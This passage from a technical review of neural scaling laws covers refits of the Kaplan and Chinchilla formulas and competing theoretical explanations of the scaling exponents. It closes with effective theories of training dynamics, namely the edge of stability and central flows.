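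Kaplan's plot should have bent visibly under this formula, but it looked straight. Pearce and Song found that leaving out the embedding hides the bend. In their artificial data, Kaplan's formula fits well at small scale when compute excludes the embedding, and the Chinchilla formula fits better when compute includes it. They recovered exponents of 0.066 to 0.069 under Kaplan's conditions. The two simplifications roughly cancelled over the range Kaplan and colleagues measured, but they do not cancel for larger models.

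### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla fit also had faults. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and very little text per parameter.

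Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula and got a different answer, mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the original fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The same fault explains the original confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would need about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, raising the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

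| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refit gives a power of 0.51 for N, in line with the two estimates that do not use the formula. It also implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. The original constants imply a much smaller model than Chinchilla, with about 70 tokens per parameter by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate.

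Putting both sets of constants into the allocation formula shows how a small difference in the fit grows with scale.

| Compute (operations) | Best N and D, original | Loss | Best N and D, refit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.2 billion, 75 billion | 2.30 | 2.8 billion, 60 billion | 2.31 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 1.92 | 72 billion, 1.3 trillion | 1.97 |
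| 10²⁶ | 420 billion, 39 trillion | 1.79 | 1.0 trillion, 16 trillion | 1.88 |

At 10²¹ operations, which is within the range of the experiments, the two losses differ by 0.01, about the precision of the recovered data. At 10²⁶ operations, the recommended networks differ in size by a factor of 2.4.

The best model size for a given amount of compute is hard to pin down partly because the loss changes little near the optimum. With the refitted constants, Gopher's mix of parameters and data gives a loss of 1.993, against 1.974 for the best mix at the same compute. A flawed experiment could easily miss this 1 per cent difference. But loss falls so slowly with compute that an optimally divided run could reach 1.993 with a little over half the operations.

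### Recent fits and bending curves

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 summarised the trend with a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce it. Li and colleagues also showed with their own analysis that changing such details alters a study's conclusions, and they drew up a checklist for future work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews the disputes and supports Chinchilla's guidance.

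*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also describes systematic biases in the parabola method. A parabola is symmetric, but the valley in the Chinchilla formula, plotted against log N, is symmetric only when α = β. Otherwise the fitted parabola's minimum falls to one side of the true minimum. If the sampled sizes are in the same position relative to the true minimum at every budget, the error multiplies N by a constant and doesn't change the exponent. If their position drifts as the budget grows, the exponent shifts too. So one of the two estimates that support a value near 0.5 depends more on the formula's shape than it seemed to.

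*Predictable Scale* (2025) introduces a new formula, Farseer, and claims that it fits significantly better and extrapolates better than Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's coupling of N and D. In Chinchilla's formula the parameter and data terms simply add, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the network. In Kaplan's, N and D sit inside one bracket, so the gain from data depends on N.

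On the full set of Farseer runs, the coupled formula cut the baseline's error by about half inside the fitted range, and by more than half when extrapolating in N or in D alone. In the farthest extrapolation the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 for the coupled formula and 2.46 for the baseline, each uncertain by almost 0.2. One variant of the Chinchilla formula had a lower error there, 0.79. When the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the coupled formula had the lowest error in the farthest extrapolation, by a factor of six. The ranking depends on which runs are fitted and how far the formulas are extrapolated, even though R² on the full set was at least 0.995 for every formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) argues more generally that near-equal fits to scaling data can give widely diverging extrapolations.

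In several of the original studies, the data bend in ways that no simple formula captures. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump in their compute curve where the best network changed from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Their joint formula also failed on the smallest dataset, where a single pass through the text took only 40 training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues split their line of best runs into thirds and got a different slope from each. This suggested to them that even smaller networks might be best at large compute budgets, a question they left to later work.

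### The laws against the tests

Kaplan and colleagues varied compute over eight orders of magnitude and parameter count over six. Because the exponents are so small, the loss changed by a factor of only about 2.5 over the compute range and 2.9 over the parameter range. That is too little to rule out a floor on the loss, and later evidence favours one.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas for compute and data contradict each other at very large scale, because compute-efficient training would use too little text to reach the loss that the compute formula predicts. The two formulas cross at around 10⁴ petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail there or earlier, but thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, Chinchilla's training run used about 6,700 petaflop-days,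 which is within that uncertainty range.

Kaplan's allocation failed as a guide to larger models. Chinchilla's passed a test at nearly 200 times the largest budget in the parabola experiments. But that test, a comparison with Gopher, was loosely controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed the optimizer and stored the weights at higher precision. They report that those changes alone improved a smaller model. They also had only two comparable runs at that scale, and comparing models with 70 and 280 billion parameters cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.46 from one of 0.51.

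The allocation exponent is the steadiest of the fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, and Porian and colleagues reached about the same value with different data and models. The exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β, so errors that change both in the same proportion cancel. E and β were less stable, moving by several standard errors when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Hoffmann data. Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, whose constant is the same for every gas, but they conceded that N_c and D_c depend on how the software splits text into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning.

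Nobody had calculated the constants in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues cited mathematical results suggesting that α and β are each one half, but measured about a third for each. Separate work has tried to explain the exponents theoretically. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a theory among their caveats, and added that without one, or a systematic account of the corrections to their scaling laws, it is "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

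## Competing explanations of the scaling exponents

Several theories derive a power law for the loss and connect its exponent with something measurable, such as the dimension of the data or the frequency of words. Many of them rank whatever a network has to learn by importance, assume that limited parameters or data let it learn only the first K items, and add up the loss from the rest. If importance falls as a power law, so does that sum. These theories differ in what the items are and how fast K grows.

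### Flat pieces on a data manifold

Photographs of real things fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A small colour picture of a cup on a turntable consists of thousands of numbers, but pictures of that cup vary along only one direction, its angle. Mathematicians call a smooth, possibly curved set like this a manifold, and its dimension d is the number of independent directions within it. In 2020 Sharma and Kaplan argued that d determines the exponent for network size.

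Many networks use a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the output a patchwork of flat pieces. Suppose that N parameters provide about N pieces, each covering a region of side s. These regions fill a d-dimensional manifold when N times s to the power d is constant, so s shrinks as N to the power −1/d. A flat piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s², because the first thing it leaves out is the curvature. The squared error is then

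$$\text{error} \propto (s^2)^2 = s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The exponent is 4/d, and Sharma and Kaplan expected the same value for the loss that classifiers and language models use. They confirmed the formula by training networks on data labelled by a random network, which let them choose d. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models.

Text is harder to explain this way because, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) object in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious manifold. The network turns tokens into vectors, which may lie near a manifold, but then d describes the trained network as well as the data. The manifold's dimension also may not be the relevant quantity. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recall an earlier suggestion that, for functions built from simple operations, d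 should be the largest number of inputs to any one operation. For example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) has four inputs, but each of its operations takes only two, so d would be 2 rather than 4.

### Variance and resolution

Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, widened this argument in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They distinguished two reasons why a finite network or dataset does worse than an infinite one.

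Variance-limited scaling comes from randomness in the training sample or the starting weights. When there are far more examples than parameters, training on D examples gives weights that differ by about 1/√D from the best weights, which unlimited data would give, much as the share of heads in D coin tosses differs from one half. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the weights raises it in proportion to the square of that error, and therefore to 1/D. A similar argument applies when a network of width n has far more parameters than examples. Its random starting weights add a loss proportional to 1/n, compared with an infinitely wide network. Both exponents are 1 for any task.

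In resolution-limited scaling, the network has too few parameters, or the dataset too few examples, to capture the detail of the task. The exponent then depends on the data, as in the manifold argument. The exponents measured for language models are far below 1, which suggests that they are in this regime. For very wide networks, Bahri and colleagues also obtained the resolution-limited exponents from the spectrum of a kernel, without referring to a manifold.

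### Modes beyond a cutoff

A kernel describes a model that is linear in its parameters. Such a model combines a fixed list of functions of the input, called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures how readily the model learns it, and the list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. The function to be learned is a sum of the same modes with coefficients c. Suppose that both fall as power laws, with a and b greater than 1:

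$$\lambda_k = k^{-b}, \qquad c_k^2 = k^{-a}$$

In 2020 Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan used methods from statistical physics to calculate the typical test error of a kernel model after D random examples. For large D, with exact labels and squared error, the model learns a share λₖ/(λₖ + κ) of mode k, where κ is the solution of

$$\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa} = D$$

The examples therefore supply D units of learning in total, and modes with large eigenvalues take up most of them. The error is

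$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{1-S}\sum_k c_k^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_k+\kappa}\right)^2, \qquad S = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k\left(\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa}\right)^2$$

Let K be the mode whose eigenvalue equals κ, so that κ = K to the power −b. The model has learned exactly half of mode K, more of the modes before it and less of those after it. Replacing the first sum by an integral over u = k/K gives

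$$D \approx K\int_0^\infty \frac{du}{1+u^b} = K\,\frac{\pi/b}{\sin(\pi/b)}$$

For b = 2 the cutoff is K = 0.64D, and for any b it is proportional to the amount of data. The same substitution gives S = 1 − 1/b, so the factor in front of the error is the constant b.

The modes beyond the cutoff stay almost entirely unlearned and contribute

$$\sum_{k>K} k^{-a} \approx \int_K^\infty k^{-a}\,dk = \frac{K^{-(a-1)}}{a-1} \propto D^{-(a-1)}$$

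Each mode before the cutoff leaves a small remainder, and together they contribute

$$\sum_{k<K} \left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^{2b} k^{-a} = K^{-2b}\sum_{k<K} k^{2b-a}$$

If a is less than 2b + 1, this also falls as K to the power −(a − 1). If a is greater, the first few modes dominate the sum, which falls as K to the power −2b. The data exponent is therefore the smaller of a − 1 and 2b. With a = 1.3 and b = 2, the exponent is 0.3, so ten times the data halves the error.

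The number κ acts as a ridge, a penalty on large weights that statisticians add to keep a model from fitting noise in the data. This model has no such penalty, but *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, by Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, explains that κ is still positive because random fluctuations in a finite sample act as an extra ridge. The paper derives the test error of several linear models in a few lines and identifies where their power laws come from. It also finds a regime in which a model has more parameters than examples but is still limited by the randomness of its features. Because the paper studies regression, it derives an exponent from a given spectrum but does not establish which spectrum, if any, describes a language model.

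The solvable model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully also accounts for network size. It predicts from N random features of data with a power-law spectrum. The smaller of N and the number of training examples, D, limits how much of the spectrum the model can learn, and the loss falls with the same exponent whichever one is the limit. N and D should therefore grow at the same rate, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that both should grow roughly as the square root of compute. Zhengkang Zhang later solved the model with an explicit ridge penalty and traced the symmetry between N and D to a duality in the equations.

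All these calculations assume fixed modes, whereas real networks adapt theirs to the data. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan measured the effect of this adaptation in a solvable model that can adapt its features. Adaptation nearly doubled the exponent for training time on targets too rough for the starting kernel, and left it unchanged on easier targets.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues replace smooth modes with discrete skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. Their hypothesis has three parts: a network either has a skill or lacks it, it learns the most useful skills first, and the frequencies with which predictions call on the skills follow a power law. In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the probability that it needs skill k is

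$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}$$

where the constant ζ(1 + α) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let L₀ be the average loss on a prediction whose skill the network lacks, and L₁ the loss once it has the skill. A network with the first K skills then has the loss

$$L(K) = L_1\sum_{k\le K}p_k + L_0\sum_{k>K}p_k = L_1 + (L_0-L_1)\sum_{k>K}p_k$$

and replacing the last sum by an integral gives

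$$L(K) \approx L_1 + \frac{L_0-L_1}{\zeta(1+\alpha)}\int_K^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = L_1 + \frac{L_0-L_1}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, K is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is α. For data, suppose a network needs the same number τ of examples of each skill to learn it. The last skill it learns then satisfies D × p_K = τ, so K grows as D to the power 1/(1 + α) and the data exponent is α/(1 + α). Training in a single pass gives the same exponent if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

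Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask the network saw 100 random bits and had to report whether the sum of three particular ones was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell abruptly, at different times for different subtasks, but the average loss fell smoothly. It roughly followed the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data, with more scatter for parameters. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but not that language has that structure.

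"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also examines seven models from Pythia, a public family of language models trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Across the six smallest, loss fell as parameter count to the power −0.083. The fit excluded the largest model, which did not follow the trend. If models learn skills in order of frequency, this exponent implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k to the power −1.083. To look for these skills, the paper takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently, and groups those whose loss gradients pointed in similar directions. Many groups were interpretable, such as one for predicting the next number in a sequence. Between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, size fell as rank to the power of about −1.24.

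The agreement is weaker than it looks because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so their measurement allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Their formula includes a floor, L₁, but they fitted the Pythia models without one. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the six models with a floor and got an exponent nearly twice as large. This moves the prediction towards the measured slope, but the clustering is too imprecise to distinguish the two values.

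An α of 0.083 also seems strange because, by the formula above, a network with the million most useful skills would still lack the skill it needs for 30 per cent of its predictions, and halving that share would take over 4,000 times as many skills. Michaud and colleagues considered discreteness their riskiest assumption. For most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which they explained by supposing that one prediction can draw on many skills. They conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

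### Features packed into too few dimensions

A network of width n represents each token as a list of n numbers, or an arrow in n dimensions. Only n arrows can be at right angles to one another, yet a language model with a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. It can do so by using arrows that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that these overlaps are an important source of the way loss scales with model size.

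They tested the idea on a toy model trained to compress a long list of features into n numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each feature is usually zero, and some features appear more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights at each step. With positive weight decay, the model kept only the most frequent features, and its loss was the total frequency of the features it dropped, the same sum as in the skills model. When the frequency of the kth most common feature fell as k to the power −(1 + α), the scaling exponent was about α. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies did not.

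When they made weight decay negative, which pushed every arrow towards length one, the model represented all the features, with overlaps. The loss then came mainly from interference, where the presence of one feature adds a false signal to another in proportion to the overlap of their arrows. For arrows of length one in random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/n, because the squares of the n components add up to 1 and no direction is special. Even the best arrangement cannot do much better. If F arrows share n dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

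$$\sqrt{\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)}}$$

which approaches 1/√n when F is much larger than n. Squared error therefore falls as 1/n. In the experiments the width exponent stayed near 1 for power-law, exponential and linearly falling frequencies alike, and rose above 1 only when a power law was steep.

Token frequencies in real text fall roughly as 1/k, which corresponds to α near 0. The toy model would then improve very slowly with width if it had no superposition, whereas with superposition the exponent should be 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that Liu and colleagues obtained 0.91 ± 0.04 from open language models, which is close to the prediction but outside the stated error. The review accepts the measurements as support for superposition in the last layer, but says that they do not identify the cause of loss scaling throughout the network. As a more direct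 test, it proposes changing the width or the feature frequencies and checking whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to calculating an exponent for real text from something other than the loss curve. It presents the theory that Wyart announced for the case in which data is the limiting resource. The theory is based on two measurable properties of text. The first is that the next token becomes less uncertain as more of the preceding tokens are known, and the gap between that uncertainty and its limit shrinks as h to the power −g, where h is the number of preceding tokens. The second is that the correlation between two tokens h places apart falls as h to the power −c.

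A sample of D tokens measures each correlation with a random error of about 1/√D. The network can use a token h places back only if its correlation stands out from this noise, so the longest useful distance, H, satisfies

$$H^{-c} = D^{-1/2}, \qquad H = D^{1/(2c)}$$

If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that longer contexts would remove:

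$$\text{loss} - \text{floor} \propto H^{-g} = D^{-g/(2c)}$$

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The exponents they fitted to learning curves agreed with these values within the errors, for up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 points on WikiText. In a second test, which was harder to pass by chance, they plotted a separate learning curve for each context length h, then multiplied each loss by h to the power g and divided each amount of data by h to the power 2c. The curves, which had been far apart, fell on a single line.

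The prediction has no constant fitted to the learning curve, but it still depends on trained networks. g can't be measured by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the networks they trained on the most data. Different architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave consistent values, which supports their view that g is a property of the text. They also had to choose the range of distances over which to measure c on WikiText, where the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. Their rescaling multiplies the whole loss by a power of h, which doesn't allow for a floor, so the floor must be small over the range they tested or included in g.

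The largest datasets that Cagnetta and colleagues used made only a few tens of tokens of context useful. By their formula with c = 0.88, doubling that number takes 3.4 times as much text, and going from 30 tokens to 100,000, the context length of current commercial models, would take about 1.6 million times as much. They leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

### Power laws from data without power laws

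Explanations based on kernel spectra, skill frequencies and text correlations all assume a power law somewhere in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law without one. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links, generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed power laws with a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with a floor fit worse, with a mean squared error about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

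So a power law in the loss does not by itself imply one in the data. The result is weaker evidence about language, whose exponents are smaller, and an exponential is a weak alternative to test a power law against. A table of transition probabilities is also simple to learn. Counting how often each point follows another gives an excess loss proportional to 1/D, the variance-limited scaling, and the transformers improved more slowly than that.

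Barkeshli and colleagues then varied the complexity of the text by training two-layer transformers on real web text and on three simplified versions of it. The simplest version was generated by a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it, and the other two by small transformers. The table gives the average exponents and the fitted floor, which is lower for text that is easier to predict.

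| Source of the training text | Floor | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The parameter exponent falls by about half between the bigram text and real text, while the data exponent barely changes. This is evidence against any theory in which the two exponents have a fixed relation. It is also evidence against an explanation from geometry alone, because the networks had the same design and only the text changed.

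### Telling the explanations apart

Each theory can match a measured parameter exponent by adjusting one quantity. The table uses the exponents of 0.34, which Hoffmann and colleagues obtained by fitting the loss with a constant floor, and 0.076, which Kaplan and colleagues obtained without one.

| Explanation | Adjustable quantity | Value for 0.34 | Value for 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Dimension d | 12 | 53 |
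| Random features with a power-law spectrum | Power a in the target | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Discrete skills | Power in the skill frequencies | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Strong superposition | Power by which N grows with width | 2.9 | 13 |

The number of parameters N grows roughly as the square of the width if depth stays fixed, and as the cube if depth grows in proportion to width, so growth as the 13th power is implausible. Superposition therefore fits the exponent measured with a loss floor but cannot fit the one measured without it. The other explanations fit both, so the measured exponent doesn't favor any of them over the others.

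Even a more distinctive formula can follow from several different models. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the skills model's data exponent, α/(1 + α), also follows from Marcus Hutter's toy model of learning from features with power-law frequencies, and from a simple transformer layer that stores and retrieves associations. The paper itself derives power-law subtasks from a model of the data and gets the same exponent. Its networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel, whereas in Michaud and colleagues' model they learn them one by one.

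Relations between two exponents are a better test because they have no free parameters. In the skills model, the data exponent must be α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. In the model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully, the two must be equal.

| Measurement | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Skills prediction for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
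| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Same data, refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, web text | 0.354 | 0.511 | 0.261 |

The skills prediction is too low in every row, by about five standard errors in the refit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern for training steps and proposes a variant in which learning one skill sets off the next. This variant predicts that the two exponents are equal, which agrees well with the refit. The last row fits neither relation.

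Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents from first principles as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. Of the explanations here, only that of Cagnetta and colleagues has passed a version of this test on natural text, and only in small experiments on the data exponent. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of language and proves a chain of results leading from word frequencies to a scaling law, but it does not predict the observed exponents.

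Simon and colleagues allow that the scaling exponents could depend on the architecture and the optimizer as well as the statistics of the text, and cite two 2026 papers. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* proposes a single exponent of one third for training time when a few outcomes carry most of the probability. Barkeshli and colleagues got a parameter exponent of 0.35 on web text with standard settings and about 0.5 with a scheme that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. They call this evidence preliminary, and they also changed the batch size and context length between the two sets of runs.

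The data exponent may vary with network size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann data separately at each size, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the squared error was about a sixth of the joint formula's. Some improvement was inevitable because the separate fits had many more adjustable constants. If the variation is real, a theory has to predict how the exponent changes with network size as well as its average value.

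## Effective theories of training: the edge of stability and grokking

Theories of the scaling exponents describe a network's final loss. Researchers have also built simplified theories of how training reaches it. An effective theory now gives numerical predictions of the course of training at the edge of stability, a state in which training hovers at the limit of stability set by its learning rate. Grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples, has several competing theories, and researchers have not agreed on which variables matter.

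### The parts of an effective theory

A complete effective theory has four parts: the variables it keeps, the variables it leaves out, a reason they can safely be left out, and the range in which that reason holds. A phenomenological law, by contrast, needs only a formula and a range.

The ideal gas is a simple example. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The theory keeps the pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n. It leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule, the space the molecules take up and the forces between them. This is safe partly because the pressure adds up an enormous number of impacts. Random variation in a sum of N independent contributions is about 1/√N of the total, which here is less than one part in 10¹¹. The molecules are also far apart and fill less than a thousandth of the volume. Physicists can estimate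 the resulting error:

$$\frac{pV}{nRT} = 1 + B(T)\,\frac{n}{V} + \dots$$

B(T) measures the effect of the molecules' size and mutual attraction. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the correction is below a tenth of a per cent. It grows with density, so the formula becomes unreliable in a strongly compressed gas and fails when the gas turns liquid.

### The threshold at 2/η

Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability beside the scaling laws as a simple empirical law. It rests on a short calculation. Suppose that the loss is ½Sx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

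$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1-\eta S)\,x_t$$

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. Above that threshold, each step moves the weight past the minimum to a point farther away on the other side.

A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions in weight space. The sharpness is the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). For a quadratic loss with curvatures of 20 and 1, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2/20 = 0.1. At 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the shallow one, so both distances shrink. At 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, and after 50 steps the distance in the steep direction has grown about 9,100-fold.

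Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training examples at every step. One network had two hidden layers of width 200 and learned to sort 5,000 small photographs into ten classes. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise. At a learning rate η of 0.01, it reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to move back and forth along the steepest direction in growing swings, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump, but the weights did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, and the loss kept falling over long stretches, though not at every step.

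Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven network designs, each trained with two loss functions, and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Engineers often add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For the standard form of momentum, the quadratic calculation gives a threshold of 2(1 + m)/η, where m is the fraction carried over, and the sharpness settled there instead. Neither formula contains a fitted constant, whereas every scaling law has at least two. The threshold also predicts the effect of changing the learning rate during a run. When the experimenters cut it from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness began to rise at once and levelled off only at the new threshold.

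Training can stay below the threshold, but it is slow. In a standard image classifier trained with infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. The same network trained in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5.

The law does not hold in every setting. With stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. With cross-entropy loss, which classifiers and language models normally use, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training.

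### How the oscillation limits itself

The quadratic calculation explains where the swings start but not why they stop growing. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) attributed this limit to the cubic term in the loss, which standard analyses leave out.

A valley that narrows as it descends shows the effect. Let z be the position along the valley, x the distance from its floor, and

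$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12 S(z)\,x^2 - c\,z$$

where S increases with z and c is a positive constant. The slope along the valley is ½S′(z)x² − c. On the floor, where x = 0, each step moves the weights forward into a narrower part. Up on the walls, the term ½S′(z)x² pushes them back towards a wider part, and this push grows as the square of x. A quadratic approximation treats S as constant and so misses it. For any smooth loss, with w̄ a point on the valley floor and u the steepest direction,

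$$\nabla\text{loss}(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla\text{loss}(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The middle term makes the weights swing across the valley. The last one comes from the cubic term and also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness at every step.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two numbers describe the neighbourhood. α = −∇loss·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = |∇S|² measures how strongly the swings lower it. Then

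$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right)$$

These equations produce a repeating cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the swings grow. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, they grow by 2 per cent per step, or tenfold in about 116 steps.
3. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs α and the sharpness falls.
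4. Below the threshold the swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

After a change of variables, these are the predator-prey equations from ecology. Damian and colleagues proved, under conditions that they checked on standard networks, that gradient descent consequently stays close to the path it would take if it were constrained to S ≤ 2/η. The proof assumes that α is positive and that only one direction is beyond the threshold.

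### Central flows

In practice several directions often reach the threshold together, and their swings interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped following individual swings and calculated the average path. Averaged over many steps, x is zero, so the term that moves the weights across the valley vanishes. The average of x² is not zero. If σ² stands for it, the average path follows

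$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla\text{loss}(w) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

This is a central flow. To find σ², they used the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Along this path it changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β), which is zero only if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several directions are at the threshold, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three conditions determine it uniquely: no curvature rises above 2/η, the weights oscillate only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no variance is negative. If the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. The theory also gives the height of the measured loss curve, because oscillation with variance σ² in a direction of curvature 2/η adds ½ × (2/η) × σ², or σ²/η, to the average loss.

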